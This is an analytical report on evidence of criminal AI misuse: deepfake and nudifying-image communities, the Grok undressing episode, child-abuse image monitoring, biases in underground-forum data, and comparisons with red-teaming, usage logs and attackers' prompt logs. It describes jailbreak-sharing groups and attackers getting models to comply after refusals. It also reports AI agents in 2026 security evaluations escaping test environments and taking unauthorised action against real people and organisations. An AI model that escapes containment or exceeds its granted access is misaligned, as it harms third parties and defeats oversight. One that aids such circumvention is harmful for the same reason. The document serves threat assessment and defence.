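According to The Decoder, a 2026 study of almost 2.8 million messages from 16 Italian and Spanish Telegram groups and channels found that members shared prompts for the mainstream tools Grok and Gemini. They also posted disguised links, of which about 19% led to nudifying bots and half to AI "girlfriend" generators.

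On 4chan, 22.6% of the 16,876 requests got a response. Cui and colleagues counted a request as answered if a sexual AI image or video of the same person appeared in the same thread, which they mostly checked with face recognition. They think the true rate is higher because the software misses unclear faces. But the method could also count an image that someone had posted for another reason, especially if it showed a celebrity.

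People who request images generally lack the skills to make them, so they depend on those who can. The study found 61 accounts that posted under a name and shared at least five items each. Together they posted 4,981 items, or 20.7% of the total, and the most active account posted 780. More than 90% of posts on the board were anonymous, so nobody knows how many people posted the rest. Requests peaked when the most active account opened new threads, and 17 of the 61 accounts gave others technical advice.

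Evaluators can use these numbers as an unusually concrete baseline. People without a tool had to wait for a stranger to fulfill their request, and roughly three in four apparently got nothing in that thread. An image generator that fulfilled the same requests immediately would give them considerable uplift, even if its pictures were no better than Stable Diffusion's. The uplift would be smaller for people willing to use a nudifying website, so evaluators would have to include such sites in the comparison.

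### The supply chain, and what happened when parts of it closed

Most safety measures are designed for large commercial models, which are only one part of the problem. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, described face-swapping models made by independent programmers and nearly 200 nudifying programs, many of them built on such models. They compared these with the safeguards in a 2024 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and found that the safeguards often did not fit:

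- Labels that mark an image as AI-generated do not prevent the harm, because people suffer from sexual images of themselves even when everyone knows they are fake.
- Filters that remove known illegal images from training data work better for images of children, which are always illegal, than for images of adults, which do not show whether the person consented.
- Keyword blocking and red-teaming with hostile prompts assume that the user types a request, but many nudifying tools need only a photograph.

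In a broader study, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) used more than a hundred sources to identify 11 kinds of technology involved in sexual-image abuse, from training data to app stores and payment companies. For example, one audit of 85 nudifying websites found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. Ding and colleagues knew of no study of which models nudifying apps run on, so the 4chan results can't be assumed to hold for those apps.

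The map also helps explain why closing one site or banning one type of model has had limited effect. Reddit banned its main deepfake community in February 2018 under public pressure, and many members moved to MrDeepFakes. That site closed in May 2025 after a company permanently withdrew an essential service. The company has not been identified, so it is unclear whether monitoring, press coverage or something else led it to act.

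In April 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that depict real people. Ding and colleagues do not say why. That year, 47 US state attorneys general urged Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies to cut off sellers of nudifying tools. Their request shows that officials saw payments as a way to apply pressure, but it does not show that payment companies caused Civitai's ban.

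Banned models remained available. Emanuel Maiberg of the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. In early 2026, Cui and colleagues found 4chan members sharing 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexual, nearly all through one archive of models removed from other sites. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the models in that archive at least once. The bans may still have made the models harder for newcomers to find, but neither count measured this.

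The link with press coverage is clearer for app stores. In 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 nudifying apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Ding and colleagues report that both companies removed dozens of them after the press covered the findings.

### Grok and the Telegram channel

In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to undress women and children in other people's photographs. Grok posted the results publicly on X, so anyone could see them without monitoring a hidden community.

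The scale is uncertain. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, reported that a researcher had found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images in 24 hours, while Ding and colleagues give a similar figure per hour. The hourly figure fits better with the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate, reported by 404 Media, of about three million sexualised images around the turn of the year. Cui and colleagues give the period as 11 days, or more than 11,000 images an hour. About 23,000 of the three million appeared to show children.

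On 7 January 2026, 404 Media published Maiberg's report on a Telegram channel where members shared ways to get round Grok's limits. The channel had thousands of users, according to Ding and colleagues. Maiberg wrote, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok*, that he had followed the community for a couple of years and had come to see abusive sexual images as an unavoidable consequence of offering AI image generators, although some companies did more than others to prevent them. Indicator quotes a member who complained that the public requests on X would ruin things for everyone and "should be done in private groups".

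As that member expected, publicity brought restrictions. On 9 January, X limited some of Grok's image tools to paying users. X took its strongest action on 14 January, according to Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*.

Public anger and government pressure are well-documented causes of X's retreat. On 5 January a European Commission spokesman called the images illegal and "appalling" (Fortune, 2026). British, French, German and Indian officials threatened action, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes the retreat as a response to global outrage.

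The Telegram report came out two days before the first limits, but it probably had little influence on them, because the images on X were already causing an outcry. Monitoring had revealed the problem long before X acted. Gizmodo covered 404 Media's discovery in spring 2025 that Grok would undress women, and a University of Oxford commentary says that several warnings before the outcry went unheeded.

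X's restrictions did not end the abuse either. On 9 January, analysts took only 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make abuse images of children, according to the Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform. In July, researchers at the security company Mindgard said repeated attempts with one jailbreak could still produce prohibited images, but Grok refused every time journalists tried it for Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026).

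### Child abuse images on dark-web forums

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, has legal permission to search for and assess child sexual abuse images. In 2023 its analysts spent a month studying one dark-web forum. They found 20,254 AI-generated images and selected 11,108 as potentially criminal, which 12 specialists then assessed in 87.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *Experts report alarming rise in AI-generated child pornography content*. That is about 28 seconds per image. The specialists judged 2,978 to be illegal under UK law, including 2,562 realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Worst nightmares’ come true*.

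The foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) gives a 2025 total of 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos from across the open and dark web, identified through public reports and the analysts' own searches. This total can't be compared with the earlier count of 2,978 images, which covered one forum in one month.

AI-generated videos increased most, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Some of this increase may reflect where analysts looked, but it also followed a large improvement in video models. Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other illegal videos.

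All of these annual figures are probably too low. Analysts record an image as AI-generated only if its source or the data attached to the file indicates this. As the images become more realistic, analysts will classify more of them as photographs, so the count could level off even while production rises. The foundation also can't see models and images that offenders keep on their own devices or exchange over encrypted networks.

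The forum discussions show which tools offenders prefer. In December 2025, analysts found 202 specially adapted models on one forum, including some trained to reproduce the likeness of known victims. Threads about developing such models had tens of thousands of views. Members keep improving the models and comparing results, which is good evidence of sustained use.

These offenders mostly avoid cloud services such as Grok. They warn one another that a company could keep their data and identify them, and some forums ban members who try such services. Masnick and Bode of the website Techdirt write that several people have been arrested for making abuse images with Grok, in some cases after X reported them.

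There are exceptions. In January 2026 a member of a dark-web forum posted 16 images and said Grok had made them. The foundation found three of them illegal but could not verify where they came from.

The foundation cites Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff's *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material — What's the Harm?* (2025) on offenders who consider using AI to disguise the people and places in real abuse images. Its analysts saw members of one forum exchanging advice on how to do this. This makes it harder for police to find the child, and an evaluation that tests only whether a model can generate new images would miss that danger.

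### UK law on testing image models

Developers can't simply test whether a model will produce abuse images of children, because any image the test produced would be illegal. The UK government therefore proposed letting designated bodies run such tests legally. *Harm without limits* welcomes the change and says the foundation is ready to test models before and after their release.

When the foundation published that report in early 2026, the Crime and Policing Bill was at a late stage in the House of Lords and expected to become law within weeks. The bill also criminalises making, possessing or supplying a model designed to produce abuse images, and extends the ban on abuse manuals to instructions for making such images with AI.

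Monitoring is more likely to have influenced this law than any of the company decisions. The foundation documented adapted models on forums before the government announced the new offence in February 2025, and it works with legislators as well as AI companies. But the order of events does not prove that its forum evidence persuaded ministers. The foundation also campaigns for stricter rules and hopes to be one of the testers, so its account of its influence needs support from other sources.

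How much the testing helps will depend on what the testers try. Testers who only type requests into a model as released will learn how well its refusals and filters work, but the evidence from 4chan and the dark-web forums is mostly about people who adapt a downloaded model or start from a photograph. Cui and colleagues recommend that developers of open models test, before release, how easily people could adapt the models for abuse.

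## Who is missing from forum data, and what does silence prove?

Forum archives mostly record people who talk in public, in English, on sites that anyone can join. They contain much less from closed groups and from people who make money without talking about it. These gaps tend to hide criminal uses of AI, while advertisements, scams and machine-written posts make AI look more important than it is. The errors don't cancel out, because the gaps mainly hide skilled use and the exaggeration mainly concerns products aimed at beginners. If a technique never comes up, that is fairly good evidence that few people use it, but poor evidence that nobody does.

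### Closed groups and quiet earners

Hughes and colleagues studied only forums that are open to anyone. They acknowledge that this gives little insight into invitation-only groups, larger criminal operations and people who communicate only in private. If those people use AI more skilfully than the average forum member, data from open forums understates what criminals can do with it.

Forum studies were missing data from closed venues before chatbots existed. *All Your Cards Are Belong To Us* (2016), a study of five forums for stolen payment cards, had to leave out their VIP sections. According to Kaspersky, a security company, Telegram's automation favours cheap, high-volume goods that take little skill to sell, such as leaked bank cards. Kaspersky says deals that depend on trust, such as the sale of an undisclosed software flaw, stay on dark-web forums where members need a reputation. A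 researcher who monitors only open channels will therefore see a larger share of cheap tools than the whole market contains.

Even on an open forum, many members say little in public. In the leaked database of nulled.io that Hoheisel and colleagues studied, about 599,000 accounts registered between January 2015 and May 2016, but only about 300,000 users posted publicly, and about 33,000 started a thread. Of those who started threads, 37.5% started at least one that was openly criminal, and the rest started only harmless or ambiguous ones.

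Some of the quiet members probably never committed a crime, but others were active in private messages. Almost half of the 23,968 people who sent private messages in 2015 started no thread that year. People who started many ambiguous threads were especially likely to send private messages, more so than people who started openly criminal ones. They may have kept their public posts vague and discussed the details privately, but Hoheisel and colleagues did not classify the private messages, so they could not check this.

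Dupont and colleagues warn that forum members may hold back their most valuable knowledge to stay ahead of competitors, so what they discuss may be mostly common knowledge. This makes criminal use of AI look less advanced than it is.

### A few people write much of the talk

Sundriyal and colleagues selected 4,468 Dread accounts because they were active in at least three of the six stages of fraud, not because they posted the most. These accounts were 8.8% of the total and wrote 48.4% of the content, so the 4,468 most prolific accounts must have written at least as large a share. The selected accounts had a median of 15 posts and comments, spread over 206 days, compared with a median of two in less than a day for everyone else.

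A core of 89 accounts took part in all three later stages and at least one earlier stage. They wrote about 25,000 posts and comments, or 6.8% of the total, with an average of 285 per account.

When a few members write most of the posts about AI, estimates of AI use can be too high or too low. A few enthusiastic regulars can inflate the number of mentions, and if they leave the site, mentions will fall even though other members still use AI. Sundriyal and colleagues counted 1,102 AI mentions on Dread, but not the people who made them, so the mentions could come from a thousand people or a hundred.

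Comparisons between boards have the same weakness. The busiest 10% of authors wrote 62.5% of the content on the fraud-method boards and 45.8% on the banking board. A difference in how often two boards mention AI may partly reflect how much their most active authors post.

### Other languages and changing slang

Hughes and colleagues searched only for English terms. A Russian thread would match if somebody typed "GPT" in Latin letters, but not if the members used only Russian words. Searching only in English lowers the estimate of how much criminals discuss AI. It also treats English-speaking forums, which have their own habits and specialities, as representative of the rest.

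Commercial collections have gaps of this kind too. *Entanglement* (2022) searched the cybercrime forums that Flare monitored for members of a mainly Russian-speaking internet-marketing forum. Flare covered more than 100 forums at the time but did not necessarily focus on Russian-speaking ones, so the number of marketing-forum members found on cybercrime forums was a minimum.

Changing slang can cause a different error, in which a fixed list of search terms shows a decline that did not happen. In Hughes and colleagues' data, discussion of criminal chatbots fell after early 2024, and talk about jailbreaking mainstream models largely replaced it. A researcher who counted only mentions of criminal chatbots by name would have concluded that forum members were losing interest in misusing AI, when they had mostly changed tools.

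### Advertisements, scams and machine-written posts

Sellers make the supply of criminal AI look larger than it is. Dupont and colleagues counted 27 criminal AI products across 50 conversations, but 21 came up only once or twice. Some appeared unfinished or disappeared within months. Occasionally a seller corrects the impression. Hughes and colleagues quote a 2024 post in which people who claimed to have developed a much-publicised criminal chatbot wrote that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT, and that anyone could get results at least as good with a well-known jailbreak.

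Scams against buyers also add noise to forum data. One fake offer of Claude access can produce an advertisement, a complaint from the victim and several warnings, and a keyword search will count them all as talk about AI. The victim wanted an AI tool but never received one.

Chatbots also write some of the posts. Some members use them to build a reputation, and Hughes and colleagues found that some forum owners had added their own chatbots to expand news bulletins into posts, in an attempt to revive interest in the site. If the bulletin is about AI and crime, a researcher may mistake a rewritten press report for evidence that criminals are interested in AI.

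Machine-written text can distort opinions and apparent skill as well as volume. Members who polish their posts with AI may sound more knowledgeable than they are, which could mislead anyone who rates expertise from the text, as Dupont and colleagues did. Some members of one forum praised its official chatbot, but others reported that the owner was banning overly critical accounts, so the remaining posts may be too favourable.

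### What Telegram removals do to the numbers

Telegram began removing far more channels after French police arrested its chief executive, Pavel Durov, in 2024. It blocked more than 43.5 million channels and groups in 2025, according to Check Point's *Telegram’s Crackdown in 2026 and Why Cyber Criminals Are Still Winning*. Daily removals, historically 10,000 to 30,000, rose to between 80,000 and 140,000. Only about 20% of the blocked channels had links to crime that directly affects businesses, so the total is not a count of criminal channels.

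Security companies disagree about whether criminals left Telegram. Kaspersky's *SOC, TI and IR posts* reports that frequent blocks had driven cybercriminals to other messaging services, based on research into more than 800 blocked channels that existed between 2021 and 2024. Check Point found no mass move. Over three months it counted about three million Telegram invitation links on underground sites, and fewer than 6% as many for Discord. One group, AKULA, moved to the messaging app SimpleX in early 2025 but came back because too few followers went with it. According to CyberInsider, another security company, KELA, had also found no exodus in late 2024.

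The two accounts are partly compatible. Invitation links show where people advertise, and Check Point itself says some criminals now use other apps for one-to-one conversations. A researcher who monitors Telegram may therefore see the advertisements but miss the deals.

Removals make it hard to follow activity over time even when nobody leaves Telegram. *DarkGram* (2024) covered 339 channels, of which 64 disappeared during the study. Of those 64, 52 had posted links to replacements, and a median of 43.8% of followers moved within a week. For a channel with 8,000 followers, the median in the study, that would mean about 3,500 people at the new address. The effect on a chart depends on how the researcher collects the data:

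- A researcher who follows a fixed list of channels will see posts decline as channels disappear. If all 339 channels had posted equally often, the loss of 64 would look like a 19% fall in activity.
- A researcher who adds every replacement and backup will see the number of channels grow, although the same people run them.
- A researcher who starts late can't recover deleted messages, as *A Data-Driven Analysis of the Sovereign Citizens Movement on Telegram* (2024) explains. The past then looks quieter than it was, which exaggerates growth.
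- A researcher who counts forwarded messages as new ones may see activity continue after a removal. Check Point found thousands of messages that still referred to blocked channels.

Antipov (2026), in *43,5 миллиона удаленных каналов*, reports that Open Measures, an organisation that analyses social-media archives, found about four times as many suspicious Telegram posts in its 2026 sample as in its 2025 sample. The increase began suddenly in autumn 2025. Criminals may have become more active, but bots posted some of the messages, and a bot can repeat the same advertisement in many groups. In 2024 and 2025 many criminals hid behind names that sounded like American political movements, but in 2026 they more often posed as cryptocurrency communities. A researcher who looked for channels by name would have lost track of them.

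Nobody has a complete list of criminal channels. Ricaldi, Asanache and Allodi (2026), in *TeleHunt*, began with 86 known criminal communities on Telegram and followed the invitations, usernames and forwarded messages they contained for up to three rounds. In two weeks they found 6,022 communities, of which their software classed 3,471 as criminal. No more than about 3% of their finds were communities they had already seen. If they had been close to finding every community, most links would have led to ones they already knew. But repeats were becoming more common in the third round of searches that started from dark-web forums, so the number of communities left to find may be limited.

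The starting list also affected the total. When Ricaldi and colleagues followed only invitation links, 45 communities from an open-web directory led them to 1,951 criminal ones, while 41 communities from dark-web forums led them to 1,145. The odds that a link had stopped working rose by about half with each week of age. Communities that required an administrator's approval made up less than 3.6% of the communities found, and the software skipped any community with fewer than 30 messages in a month. This method is therefore more likely to find busy groups that advertise than quiet ones that vet their members.

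### The people who write the reports

Security companies sell protection against the threats they describe. Check Point's article, for example, concludes that firms relying on Telegram's own enforcement will fall behind, and recommends continuous monitoring, which Check Point sells. The article's figures may be accurate, but the company has a commercial reason to emphasise that the threat persists. Hughes and colleagues point out that AI companies and security vendors generally keep the data behind their reports private, so outsiders can't check what the reports leave out.

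Academic work can also have commercial ties. One of the Dupont study's three authors works for Flare, which supplied the data. The paper still criticises the security industry for using fear to sell unnecessary products, so the connection did not lead it to play up the threat.

Academics also bring their own theories. Before presenting any data, Hughes and colleagues argue that the criminal underground has little capacity to invent new technology and that coding is a minor part of its business. They then call their finding of patchy, largely ineffective adoption "unsurprising". They may well be right on both counts, but their theory led them to expect little disruption. Dupont and colleagues used a theory of how innovations spread, which makes it easy to read criminals' doubts about AI as an early stage of adoption, when they could equally be a lasting judgement that AI is not worth the trouble.

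Theory matters most when researchers interpret a lack of discussion. Hughes and colleagues interpreted declining discussion of mass-produced articles as a sign of success, but interpreted the near-absence of discussion about agents as a sign that they were little used. They had reasons for treating the cases differently. But a researcher who chooses between these interpretations after seeing the data can explain almost any result, so it would be better to state in advance what pattern would count as successful use.

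### Would a real advantage have been visible?

Hughes and colleagues expect that if AI gave criminals a big advantage, it would show up on forums as services, tutorials or boasts. They cite the precedent of earlier inventions and point out that AI is fashionable, so sellers of criminal tools could use it in their marketing. They also expect techniques that work in closed groups or on other platforms to spread to the large open forums.

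Forum members discussed practical uses of AI for spam, bots and romance scams. Because they were willing to discuss at least some profitable uses, the lack of similar discussion about malware is somewhat more informative.

Timing weakens this argument, however. The researchers observe that developers sell their scripts while the scripts work well and release them for free once they become much less effective. Someone who would rather use a new technique than sell it might say nothing during its most profitable months. A lack of free guides would then show only that the technique had not yet become common.

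The forums were also not completely silent. Hughes and colleagues reported no *credible* account of AI improving malware, so they had to judge credibility. The Dread member who said he had built trojans with DeepSeek may have been lying, but a reader who rejects all such claims for lack of proof will conclude that the forums are silent whether or not some of the claims are true.

### A simple model of silence

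A simple calculation shows how much silence can prove. Suppose *n* people use a technique, and each has a probability *p* of mentioning it in a post that researchers find. If they decide independently, the chance that researchers find no mention at all is:

chance of total silence = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that each user leaves a visible mention | 10 users | 50 users | 500 users | 5,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
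| 5% | 60% | 8% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% | almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |

Even among people who like to talk, the probability that researchers see a given user's post about a technique could be as low as 1%, because several things have to happen first. Suppose one user in ten writes about the technique, a fifth of those posts appear on sites in the archive, and the search finds half of the archived posts. The probability is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1%.

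At that rate, silence is about 92 times as likely with 50 users as with 500, so it is strong evidence against wide use. It is much weaker evidence against use by a few people. Silence is certain if nobody uses the technique and 61% likely if 50 people do, so it raises the odds of no users versus 50 users by a factor of only about 1.7.

The chance that researchers find evidence of a technique on forums also depends on what people do with it. Sellers have to advertise, and if each of five sellers had an independent 50% chance of posting an advertisement that researchers find, the chance that all five would go unnoticed would be only about 3%. The argument of Hughes and colleagues therefore gives good reason to doubt that there is an open market in AI-built attack tools. It gives less reason to doubt that a gang is keeping such tools to itself, or that someone is misusing an ordinary chatbot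 and has no reason to mention it.

Three years of silence is better evidence than three months, because users have had more chances to talk. Silence about a model released last month proves very little.

### When users share a reason to keep quiet

The model assumes that each user decides independently whether to talk, but criminals often have the same reasons for secrecy. Hughes and colleagues found that from late 2024, jailbreaks for mainstream models were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Anyone with a working jailbreak had reason to fear that publicity would make it stop working even sooner. Members of one jailbreak community in the study by Shen and colleagues had apparently asked one another to keep their prompts off public platforms for this reason.

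To include shared secrecy, let *s* be the probability that all users stay silent for a common reason:

chance of total silence = s + (1 − s)(1 − p)ⁿ

If *s* is 20% and *p* is 1%, the chance of silence with 500 users rises from 0.7% to about 21%. With 50 users it rises from 61% to 68%. Silence is then 3.3 times as likely with 50 users as with 500, down from 92 times. Having more than 500 users would hardly lower the chance of silence, because it can never fall below 20%.

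Groups can have a similar effect even if the users don't all share a secret. Suppose the 500 users belong to ten gangs of 50, and each gang has a 1% chance of letting its members talk. The chance of silence then depends on ten decisions rather than 500, and is about 90%.

A large group has trouble keeping a secret because one member who wants money or attention can reveal it. Hughes and colleagues in effect argue that somebody would reveal it, which implies that *s* is small. That is reasonable for a technique known to thousands of people across rival forums, but less convincing for one known to a few gangs. Nobody has measured *s* in either case.

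### Ways to fill the gaps

Using several sources helps if their gaps differ. Ricaldi and colleagues recommend starting from both open-web and dark-web communities, because each leads to different parts of Telegram. But two English-language collections of open forums may agree because they miss the same people, and two Telegram collections may contain the same forwarded advertisement.

Random samples can reveal unexpected uses of AI but miss rare ones. If a use appears in none of the 300 threads that Hughes and colleagues chose at random, the upper limit on its frequency is about 1% at 95% confidence, so it could still appear in up to about 970 of their 97,895 threads. A random sample of posts also overrepresents heavy posters. On Dread, almost half of such a sample would come from the 8.8% of accounts active in several stages of fraud. Researchers could sample accounts instead, although one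 person may have several.

Access to closed forums addresses the largest gap, but researchers may still see only part of a site, as Mischinger and colleagues did. They also have to decide which forums are worth the effort. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) proposes choosing forums whose members include people later arrested for cybercrime, matched by their online names. Its list of arrests covered only criminals known to US authorities, so the method could undervalue a forum whose members avoid American victims or rarely get caught.

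Interviews can reach people who never post. Hughes and colleagues recommend them, and interviewers could help estimate *p* by asking people whether they would mention a useful technique in public. But participants are hard to find. *Characterising Cybercriminals* (2022), a review of earlier research, found that most studies rely on self-reports from volunteers, and that interviews through the police reach only people who were caught and agreed to talk. Some surveys also put a teenager who guessed a friend's Facebook password in the same category as a skilled attacker.

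Leaked chats show what people say when they don't expect outsiders to read it. With a leak from after 2022, researchers could find everyone who discussed an AI technique privately and check how many also mentioned it in public. That would measure *p*, at least for one community. The nulled.io database is too old for this, and leaked forums may have less careful members than other forums.

Researchers could improve the figure for *p* at little risk by estimating recall from posts they already hold. If the search found only a quarter of the relevant posts, rather than the half used in the example above, *p* would fall to 0.5%, and the chance that 500 independent users went unnoticed would rise from 0.7% to 8%. A recall estimate covers only posts that reached the archive, so it can't correct for closed groups or for people who never wrote anything.

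## How does forum evidence compare with red-teaming, usage logs and attack investigations?

Forum posts show what criminals want from AI and what frustrates them about it. They are much weaker evidence of what a model can do, how many people misuse it and what happens to victims. Developers have three other sources for those questions. In red-teaming and capability tests, testers try to get harmful behaviour from a model before attackers do. Each company's usage logs cover only its own models. Investigators of real attacks recover files from the computers of attackers and victims.

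In 2026 these sources seemed to disagree. Hughes and colleagues studied forum data up to July and found no major disruption of hacking. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on cyberattacks, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Much of the disagreement arises because the sources cover different people and different periods.

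| Source | What it shows | What it misses | When it can warn | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming and capability tests | What a model can do in skilled hands | Whether any criminal would want, afford or manage the same thing | Before release | People with access to the model, which before release often means the developer and invited testers |
| Underground forums | What people ask for, sell, try and complain about | Closed groups and people who keep quiet | When people start talking, possibly after the most profitable months | Academics who license an archive such as CrimeBB |
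| Usage logs | Attempts and sustained use of one company's models | Rival models, downloaded models and requests that look innocent | As a request arrives, although public reports come months later | The company |
| Attack investigations | What attackers did, and sometimes what it cost the victim | Attacks that nobody noticed or reported, and AI use that left no trace | After an attack has begun | The investigators and the victim, unless they publish the files |

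Forums mostly provide evidence of interest and attempts. Usage logs can also show sustained use, and attack investigations are the main evidence of harm. Red-teaming shows that an attempt could succeed, but it provides no evidence of criminal interest, attempts, sustained use or harm, because no criminals take part.

Developers need all four sources to estimate expected loss. Forums give a rough idea of how many people are interested in a crime. Usage logs show how many attempts were made with one company's products, red-teaming helps to estimate the chance of success, and attack investigations can establish the loss.

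### What laboratory tests showed in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models under conditions that make attacks easier. Its *Incident Report* says AISI gives models access to the open internet and disables some safety filters to find out what they can do. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber evaluation and found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

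Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Cisco Talos describes a more advanced case, disclosed by OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which models escaped from a closed test environment, combined several real software flaws and broke into systems in everyday use. OpenAI's testers had deliberately relaxed the safeguards.

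These incidents are strong evidence that AI agents were able to carry out a break-in by mid-2026. Hughes and colleagues had written that scenarios in which an AI breaks out and attacks other systems "seem to be science fiction", since only a few pre-release models had escaped a test environment. That judgement now looks wrong. But a test with relaxed safeguards doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get the same model to do.

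Talos concluded from the OpenAI case that "the only missing ingredient is malicious intent", but criminals would also have to get hold of an equally capable model without its safeguards, pay to run it, and find a way to make money from the access it gained.

The great advantage of testing is that it can be done before a model is widely available. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) describe how Anthropic studied the ability of its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to carry out cyberattacks before offering it to the wider public. They report that the model could find and exploit software flaws almost as well as the most skilled human researchers. Forum monitoring could not have provided this warning because forum members did not have access to the model.

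### What AI companies see in their logs

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 matches.

Most of the 832 accounts used Claude to prepare attacks, with 560 (67%) using it to develop malware and 64.7% to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between computers inside a victim's network (lateral movement).

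Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Because the points are added, someone who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a score. Anthropic wants to catch such people early, and a formula that multiplied the factors, as many risk formulas do, would give them zero. Adding the points also means that a higher score does not prove that anyone suffered more harm.

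The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. But if the true mix of attackers had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times as good at finding the riskier accounts, relative to the less risky ones, to explain the whole rise.

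How the accounts were selected is another possible cause. The 832 were a subset of the accounts Anthropic had banned, chosen because investigators knew enough about them to identify their techniques. For the same reason, the sample can't support Guru and colleagues' further conclusion that the number of people using AI for cyberattacks is growing.

Malware is more prominent in these accounts than in the forum studies, in which members mostly described ordinary programming. Anthropic was looking for malicious cyber activity, so its sample was bound to contain many malware developers. A fraudster who asks Claude to write a customer database looks like any other customer, and Anthropic has no obvious reason to ban him. Logs are therefore likely to miss the everyday uses that forum members talk about most.

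Even malware can send innocent-looking requests. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE, a program that prompts Gemini for code, then uses it to download and run more malware. Google's analysts thought the request was unlikely to seem malicious out of context. They understood its purpose because they had samples of the malware.

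Combining usage logs with an attack investigation can strengthen the evidence by linking preparation seen in the logs to a later attack. For example, a group that Google calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and login details. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence industry.

But each company's view is limited. In November 2025, Anthropic reported on an espionage campaign in which attackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, for much of the work of breaking into government and other networks. In its February 2026 edition, Google discussed attackers' interest in AI agents but said it had "not yet seen evidence of these capabilities being used in the wild". The espionage campaign's success is also disputed. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure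 rate, which outsiders cannot check because they do not have the logs.

Google's assessment changed during the year. In February, it had seen no "breakthrough capabilities" among the state-backed groups it tracks. Google Threat Intelligence Group titled its September edition *From Prompting to Autonomy*, and *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported that criminals and states were increasingly using AI to automate attacks. In November, Google wrote in its title that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold". *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that one attack framework had exploited flaws without human input. Fixes for those flaws already existed, so the framework threatened organisations that had not installed them.

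Company reports also cover people who have little to do with crime forums. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who employed them. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these staff seem to have produced much of the centre's published material. Someone who read only the operators' chats might have overestimated how much of it ChatGPT wrote.

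### Prompt logs from attackers' computers

AI applications often save a copy of the user's conversations on the user's computer. For its August 2026 analysis, Talos collected such prompt logs from attackers' machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and similar tools. The logs cover several companies' products and show what people did after a model refused, including whether they switched to another model.

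Talos describes its collection of logs as "a significant corpus" and divides the activity into three kinds. Some people used AI to write malicious code, others used it to run larger criminal operations and campaigns, and many used it to look for software flaws, including for bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay people who report flaws. Bug-bounty work is often legal, so not all the logs record crimes.

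The sample consists of people whose logs Talos could obtain. Talos writes that "actors make mistakes and chatbots leave artifacts", so attackers who cover their tracks are probably underrepresented. Its finding that "most" attackers persuaded a model to comply therefore applies only to the people in its collection.

Talos found that results depended heavily on skill. Novices built malicious tools that technically worked but did little, and struggled to improve them. Experts got the models to produce sophisticated software. This fits Hughes and colleagues' argument that AI mainly helps people who already have skills. The evidence comes from people's conversations with the models, which forum researchers rarely see.

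By contrast, Guru and colleagues argue that technical skill is a weak predictor of how much help an attacker gets from AI. In their data, skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation.

Talos judged what people managed to build, while Anthropic's score measures how concerning the misuse is. Guru and colleagues say that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. A beginner who asks for help inside a compromised network may score highly and still fail. The Talos finding is more relevant for evaluating whether beginners get uplift, although nobody has compared the beginners in that study with similar people who had no AI.

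The evidence on safeguards also conflicts. Talos reports safeguards gave little protection on any platform. In one case, a model objected to helping someone who ran DDoS attacks, which flood websites with traffic to knock them offline, but he already had his tools by then. Hughes and colleagues found "compelling evidence" that safeguards make large-scale criminal use harder for beginners. Google says Gemini refused to build prohibited tools for a Chinese group that used it several days a week.

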